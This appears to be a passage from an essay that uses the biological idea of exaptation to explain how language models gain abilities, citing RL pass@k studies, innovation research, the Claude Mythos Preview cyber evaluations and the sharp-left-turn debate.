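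Ward and colleagues found reuse in a distilled model, but Venhoff and colleagues found the least reuse in models of that kind. Their nine pairs included the one Ward and colleagues had studied, and its hybrid closed essentially none of the gap (between −5.5% and 1.2%). Both results could still be right, because distillation may have kept an old cue and built new machinery to respond to it. That would explain why steering base Llama did not make it backtrack. In that case, the cue would be an exaptation and the response would be an adaptation.

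In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) included the same pair in a study of how activations change from sentence to sentence. They sorted each model's activations into recurring internal states. Both models used between four and five states, but the reasoning model stayed in the same state from one sentence to the next 82% of the time, compared with 70% for base Llama. Fine-tuning seems to have reorganized existing parts here. But the number of states doubled in a smaller pair of Qwen models, so the pattern is not general.

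### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If RL can only favour attempts that sometimes succeed, everything it produces may already have been in the base model. Researchers test this by giving the base model many tries. A measure called pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

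$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256). If RL raises its single-try success rate to 50%, pass@256 hardly changes. A new ability should raise pass@k even when k is large.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found no such rise. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, RL-trained models did better with one try, but base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of science and maths questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead with 128 tries. Base models also gave high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions. A distilled model, by contrast, stayed ahead of its base model however many tries both had.

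One success in 256 tries could be luck, but luck explains little of what Yue and colleagues found. Answers in AIME, an American school competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read solutions to 25 school-level problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. For the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. The result also held for programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is close to impossible.

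But a model can also reach a valid solution by luck. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will get all of them right about once in 27,000 tries. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about once in eight tries. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but that is weak grounds for saying it could already solve the problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) similarly argues that RL creates new abilities by improving simple steps until long combinations of them work.

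Post-training can make a rare solution more common, but even one that the base model already reaches once in a hundred tries resembles the early geneticists' "lucky mutant" more than an exaptation, because it solved the same problem before post-training. The feathers of a running dinosaur were there all the time and did another job before they were used for flight.

In 2025, NVIDIA researchers replied to the sceptics with ProRL, a method for running RL much longer without the model's answers becoming too uniform. They argued that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model could not, even with extensive sampling. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its models on about 3,400 questions, with at least 1,024 tries at each. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never did, but it failed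 on 175 that the starting model had solved. On a graph-colouring task, the first version raised success on one try from 12% to 96%, but it and the starting model both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. Prolonged RL therefore enabled the model to solve some new problems, but it lost more than it gained. DeepSeek had already distilled the starting model from R1, so the comparison does not show what RL adds to pretraining alone.

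*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that RL mostly brings out existing abilities. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised a small model's success rate on one try from 10.0% to 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Starting each solution with "Alright", as the RL-trained model did, and changing nothing else recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 tries, the base model's success rate was about the same as the RL-trained model's (61.6% and 61.4%).

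In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used RL to train only a steering vector and left the rest of the model unchanged. A vector in the last layer closed more than half of the gap between one base model and its fully trained version. Starting the answer with "To" instead of using the vector gave about three quarters of that improvement.

A small number of changed tokens can still reflect a lot of skill. A strong chess player who chooses one move in 25 for a weaker player may well decide the game. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert the word "Wait" into solutions, the success rate fell to 4.5%, so the timing was not easy to imitate. They say that their results do not settle whether RL creates new lines of reasoning.

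On the other side, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built an artificial task so they knew exactly what pretraining had contained. They pretrained a model on a puzzle in which fixed rules replace one string of letters with another. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". Pretraining showed the model one rule at a time. RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter, with an output limit too short for it to apply the rules one at a time.

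The model began to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 tries, whereas the RL-trained model could solve such problems within 16. The same thing happened when Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. The trained model also used a shortcut that no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in seven circuits out of nine. Abdulsalam and colleagues concluded that RL builds procedures out of abilities the base model already has.

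This is good evidence of new procedures, though only the limit on length made them necessary. With a higher limit, the old rules could have solved the same problems one step at a time. The shortcuts also depended on pretraining, since RL did not reliably produce them when the pretraining examples contained few runs of successive simplifications.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no single answer because the effect of RL depends on what the base model can already do. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that combined the two, even with 64 tries. RL left two of the models at zero. The third rose to 48% on a single try because it could already solve a few of the training problems.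 The logs record that it had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once before RL. After Qu gave the models 100 worked examples that combined the operations, RL improved all three.

Cai and colleagues obtained a similar result on real maths problems. Ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. When they added a teacher's solutions to about 20 well-chosen problems before each of three rounds of RL, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to partly pretrained models raised success both on one try and over 32 tries, whereas RL after imitation only made the models more reliable at what they could already do.

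These results suggest that RL often makes existing solutions more reliable, and sometimes combines existing skills into new solutions if the model occasionally succeeds by itself or has a few examples to start from. When RL combines skills this way, the existing skills are exaptations and the new combinations are adaptations to the reward. But the experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, far smaller than the leading laboratories' models, so they cannot show how much those larger models gain from much longer RL training.

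### Who chooses the new use

Developers choose what to train a base model to do, whereas no one chooses what a wing will be co-opted for. Post-training therefore meets Larson and colleagues' criterion, an intended reassignment of function, better than anything in nature does. It fits less easily with Gould and Vrba's account of undirected origins, which applies to a skill from pretraining only if the developers chose the text just to make a good general predictor.

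Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns from selected material, such as worked reasoning, before RL begins. Qu describes its purpose as getting the model into a state from which RL can work. A skill the model learns this way exists partly because of its later use. In mid-training, developers prepare a trait for a later use, which the word "preadaptation" wrongly suggested that evolution does.

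When laboratories train directly for coding or reasoning, the resulting skill is an adaptation. The reward in *DAPO* depends on solving maths problems correctly, so training selects whatever helps with that, and the skill is then used for the same purpose. Some of its parts may be older, just as a penguin's flipper is a modified wing. The ability to add may come from predicting text, while the habit of checking a sum at the right moment comes from the reward. A coding skill trained this way can later become an exaptation if somebody uses it for something the training never rewarded, such as finding security flaws.

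## Whether new uses can be foreseen: evidence from technology and AI

If training a model to write software also enables it to find security flaws, its developers would want to know before attackers do. Engineers and drug companies had trouble foreseeing new uses for what they made long before AI, and scholars of innovation adopted the term "exaptation" to study this problem.

### Ovens, optical fibre and drugs

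In 1945 Percy Spencer, an engineer at Raytheon, found that a magnetron had melted a candy bar in his pocket. Magnetrons produced the microwaves in radar sets. Raytheon modified the magnetron for cooking and introduced the first microwave oven two years later. The business scholars Nicholas Dew, Saras Sarasvathy and Sankaran Venkataraman proposed in 2004 that entrepreneurs often create new markets this way, by finding another use for something that already exists. Larson and colleagues noted that records usually show both the old use and the new.

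Some new uses are foreseen. Gino Cattani of New York University studied how the American glassmaker Corning came to make optical fibre, to learn how foresight and luck combine in such cases. According to Research Features, which summarizes his work, Corning drew on its long experience with speciality glass, and did so again for the tough glass on mobile phones. Foresight played a large part in the case of optical fibre. In 1966 the engineers Charles Kao and George Hockham calculated that glass fibres could carry telephone traffic if the glass absorbed little enough light, and Corning made such a fibre in 1970. Corning's use of its existing skills was an exaptation, even though Kao and Hockham had identified the new use before anyone could make a suitable fibre.

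Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017), in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, counted exaptations among new uses of medicines instead of relying on anecdotes. They chose medicines because American regulators approve each drug for specific uses before it goes on sale, and doctors may then prescribe it for other conditions. The approved uses provide a baseline, and databases record the later ones. About 42% of the new uses were exaptations, as were most of the radical innovations in the sample. Nearly all the radical innovations were in markets far from the drug's original one.

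Andriani and colleagues counted a new use as an exaptation only if there was demand for it. By this rule, a cake pan is exapted when a shop sells it to people who throw it, even if nobody alters the pan, but not when a designer merely imagines it as a flying toy. The rule avoids guesswork about intentions, but it groups lucky accidents with uses that somebody predicted and then tested. The 42% therefore doesn't measure how many of the new uses were foreseeable. Some surely weren't. Marsilid, a tuberculosis drug, became the first antidepressant after it made patients euphoric, at a time when doctors considered it heresy to treat the mind with synthetic chemicals.

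The position paper by Lotfi and colleagues extends the argument to AI research. Engineers built graphics chips to draw images, and researchers later trained neural networks on them. U-Net, a network design for analysing biomedical images, became the core of image generators. The attention mechanism was developed for machine translation and later used in AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody could have planned these later uses. To reduce the "exaptation tax" that they blame on benchmarks, they want long-term funding and protected venues for work that benchmarks cannot compare.

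Some of their examples are poor evidence that benchmarks hold back ideas that would prove useful later. Graphics chips survived because people bought them for graphics, and attention caught on because it improved translation. Success in the first use preserved these ideas until people found the second, much as warmth did for feathers. Neural networks are a better example. In the late 1990s they lost to support vector machines on benchmarks, and most researchers turned away from them until faster chips and more data became available. But neural networks survived too, and measuring the full harm done by benchmarks would require counting the ideas that disappeared, which nobody can do.

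### Why nobody can list every use

The biologist Stuart Kauffman has a more general argument against prediction. A thing's uses depend on the thing, its surroundings and its users, and there is no definite number of ways these can combine, so no list of uses can be complete. His favourite example is a screwdriver, which can drive screws, open a tin of paint, prop up a window or serve as a weapon, among other uses.

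Gabora, Scott and Kauffman (2013), in *A Quantum Model of Exaptation*, tried to express this mathematically. They borrowed the formalism of quantum mechanics, without claiming that quantum physics has anything to do with exaptation, and wrote the state of a trait as a weighted sum of the forms it could evolve into:

$$|\Psi\rangle = \sum_i a_i\,|\phi_i\rangle$$

Each φ_i is a possible form, and the weight a_i determines how likely that form is. The possible forms depend on the function. For a primitive lung and the function of staying afloat, one possible form is a swim bladder. Somebody has to list the possible forms and contexts before using the equation, and Gabora and colleagues accept that this limits its power to predict.

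They also wrote that transfer learning, in which a computer reuses what it learned on one task for another, rarely worked on real problems because the potential for exaptation is hard to predict. This has since turned out to be wrong for language models, where pretraining followed by post-training is a form of transfer learning and works very well, although nobody listed the uses beforehand.

Marín (2025), in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, argues that a language model moves through what Kauffman calls the "adjacent possible", the states that a system can reach directly from its present one. In Marín's account, the model's past restricts where it can go next. For example, once a model has introduced the characters at the start of a story, many plots are closed to it. Marín concludes that new abilities appear in sudden steps as the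 constraints on a model interact. But the story example concerns how a single text unfolds, which is a different process from training. The plot could be unpredictable even if the model's developers knew exactly which abilities the next round of training would produce.

People can predict some uses of an object, even though Kauffman is right that no list of uses can be complete. For example, anyone who has seen a screwdriver and a tin of paint can guess that the screwdriver will open the tin. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, a study of people who adapt IKEA products, argues that users are more likely to find a new use if they start from a problem than if they start from the product. Someone who starts from the product tends to see only its usual role, a habit that psychologists call functional fixedness. Safety testers can likewise start from a harm, such as breaking into a computer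 network, and ask whether a model could cause it.

### How well abilities can be predicted

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities as ones that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps in performance came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, its chance of getting all n digits right is pⁿ. As p rises, that chance stays close to zero at first and then climbs steeply.

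A more gradual measure can give warning of a jump in a model's scores. Accuracy on the three-digit sums rose from 1% to 8% to 80% as models grew. If every answer has three digits and errors in them are independent, those scores correspond to success rates of about 22%, 43% and 93% on each digit. Measuring single digits would then have shown the smallest model making progress, even though it got almost no whole sums right. The jump still matters in practice, because a shopkeeper has no use for a total with one wrong digit.

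OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Particular skills are harder to forecast. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the skill they wanted to forecast. These models began to succeed at a smaller size than models without fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning data lowered the threshold further. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and used it to estimate the size at which models without fine-tuning would start to succeed. On four standard tests, they could in some cases tell whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the skill. That range is short compared with how much computation can grow between generations of models. Researchers must also choose the skill in advance, so the method helps forecast dangers they already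 know about but cannot reveal new ones.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained these skills and that they were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." Anthropic gave the same explanation in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the access programme.

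On this account the security skills are exaptations of skills that training built for ordinary software work. But training can favour skills that were "not explicitly trained". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the training data included public text from the internet. People write a great deal about software flaws there, so some knowledge of flaws would have lowered the loss in pretraining. Rewarding a model for repairing faulty code also rewards it for finding the fault. Skill at finding flaws is therefore probably partly an adaptation. Skill at exploiting them is more likely to be a by-product, since repairing a fault seldom requires exploiting it.

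The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing models for such skills since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected one.

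AISI had also estimated how fast these skills were growing. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not say by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

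Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI found the gain in discovering flaws much harder to judge. In May 2026, 21 large organizations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. The clear jump was therefore in exploiting flaws, a skill that ordinary software work is less likely to develop.

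AISI had foreseen this kind of skill well enough to start testing for it three years earlier, when models had very little of it. It was less accurate about how fast the skill would improve. Forecasters might estimate the pace better if they also tracked the skills that the security skills came from. Using data collected by METR, a research non-profit, AISI calculates that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for security tasks. The similarity fits Anthropic's explanation, but a broader improvement driving both would also produce it.

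### What human evolution says about sudden gains

Some researchers expect much bigger surprises than a lead of seven months, based on human evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for foraging, and people then used it to develop science and industry in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. These researchers think AI systems may take a similar "sharp left turn", becoming capable across many fields just as suddenly, and that the methods that kept them safe may fail at the same time.

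Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the human jump in capability had a cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but they pass on their genes and almost none of what they learned. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it takes about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of natural selection. Culture let people pass on some of that learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope calculates, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, the jump came from passing on learning, while brains themselves improved gradually.

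AI training doesn't waste a comparable amount of learning, because developers put most of their computation into training one large model and keep the result. Pope therefore thinks that human evolution is no evidence about how suddenly AI will improve. He allows that progress could become very fast if AI systems took over AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the one in human evolution and easier to study in advance.

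One commenter on the post objected that many animals pass on what they learn, as when birds teach their young to find food, so if this were enough to set off an explosion, other species should have built civilizations too. The commenter thought that nobody really knows why humans did, and listed rival explanations such as an evolutionary race to outwit one another. Another commenter partly defended Pope, arguing that an explosion depends on each generation passing on more than the last, which other animals seldom do. This does not explain why humans do. The first commenter still did not think the objection made evolution strong evidence for a sudden jump in AI.

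The best reply doesn't depend on evolution. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and reached superhuman strength within days. A commenter argued that language models in 2023 could not improve themselves in any similar way, and that a method that let them might produce a rapid takeoff across many fields at once. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since let them do something similar, though developers still supply the problems. Progress has sped up considerably. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI's general index of capabilities rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. But the rise has been steady, which so far fits Pope's expectation better than the commenter's.

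Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's general gains were above the earlier trend and attributed them to causes other than AI systems speeding up AI research. The model therefore jumped ahead without the feedback that Pope thought could make progress very fast, but only by months. Pope's argument is only about the speed of progress. It doesn't challenge the claim that training produces skills nobody aimed at, which direct evidence from models supports.

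### Testing for abilities nobody trained

The analogy with exaptation is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting when capabilities will appear. A developer who tests a model only for the skills it was trained for will miss its by-products. AISI's early security tests avoided this by starting from a possible harm, and they gave a baseline from when models could do very little. The origin of a skill also suggests when to test again. A large gain in coding is a reason to repeat the security tests, even if nobody has trained the model for security.

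Developers also need to repeat tests after each new stage of training, since a later stage can draw out a latent ability. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. It also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. Epoch AI likewise found that an early version was about as good at security as GPT-5.5, whereas the version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much better.

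Anthropic tested Mythos Preview at several points in training, including a version without safeguards, which can show abilities that a version with safeguards would refuse to use. Early signs of strong general abilities also led Anthropic, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour review before allowing widespread use inside the company. The review examined whether the model might behave harmfully rather than how skilled it was.

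Test results also depend on how much computation the tester allows. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates trends, so that it can compare old and new models, and says that this understates what the new ones can do. In the network simulations it allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. A model that fails a test today may pass it next year without further training, because somebody can afford to run it for longer.

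No set of tests can cover uses that nobody has thought of. Andriani and colleagues observe that once a drug is on the market, many more doctors and patients try it, including people with other illnesses, which reveals new uses. A model is likely to reveal new uses in the same way when it reaches millions of users, so developers have reason to keep studying how people use it after release.
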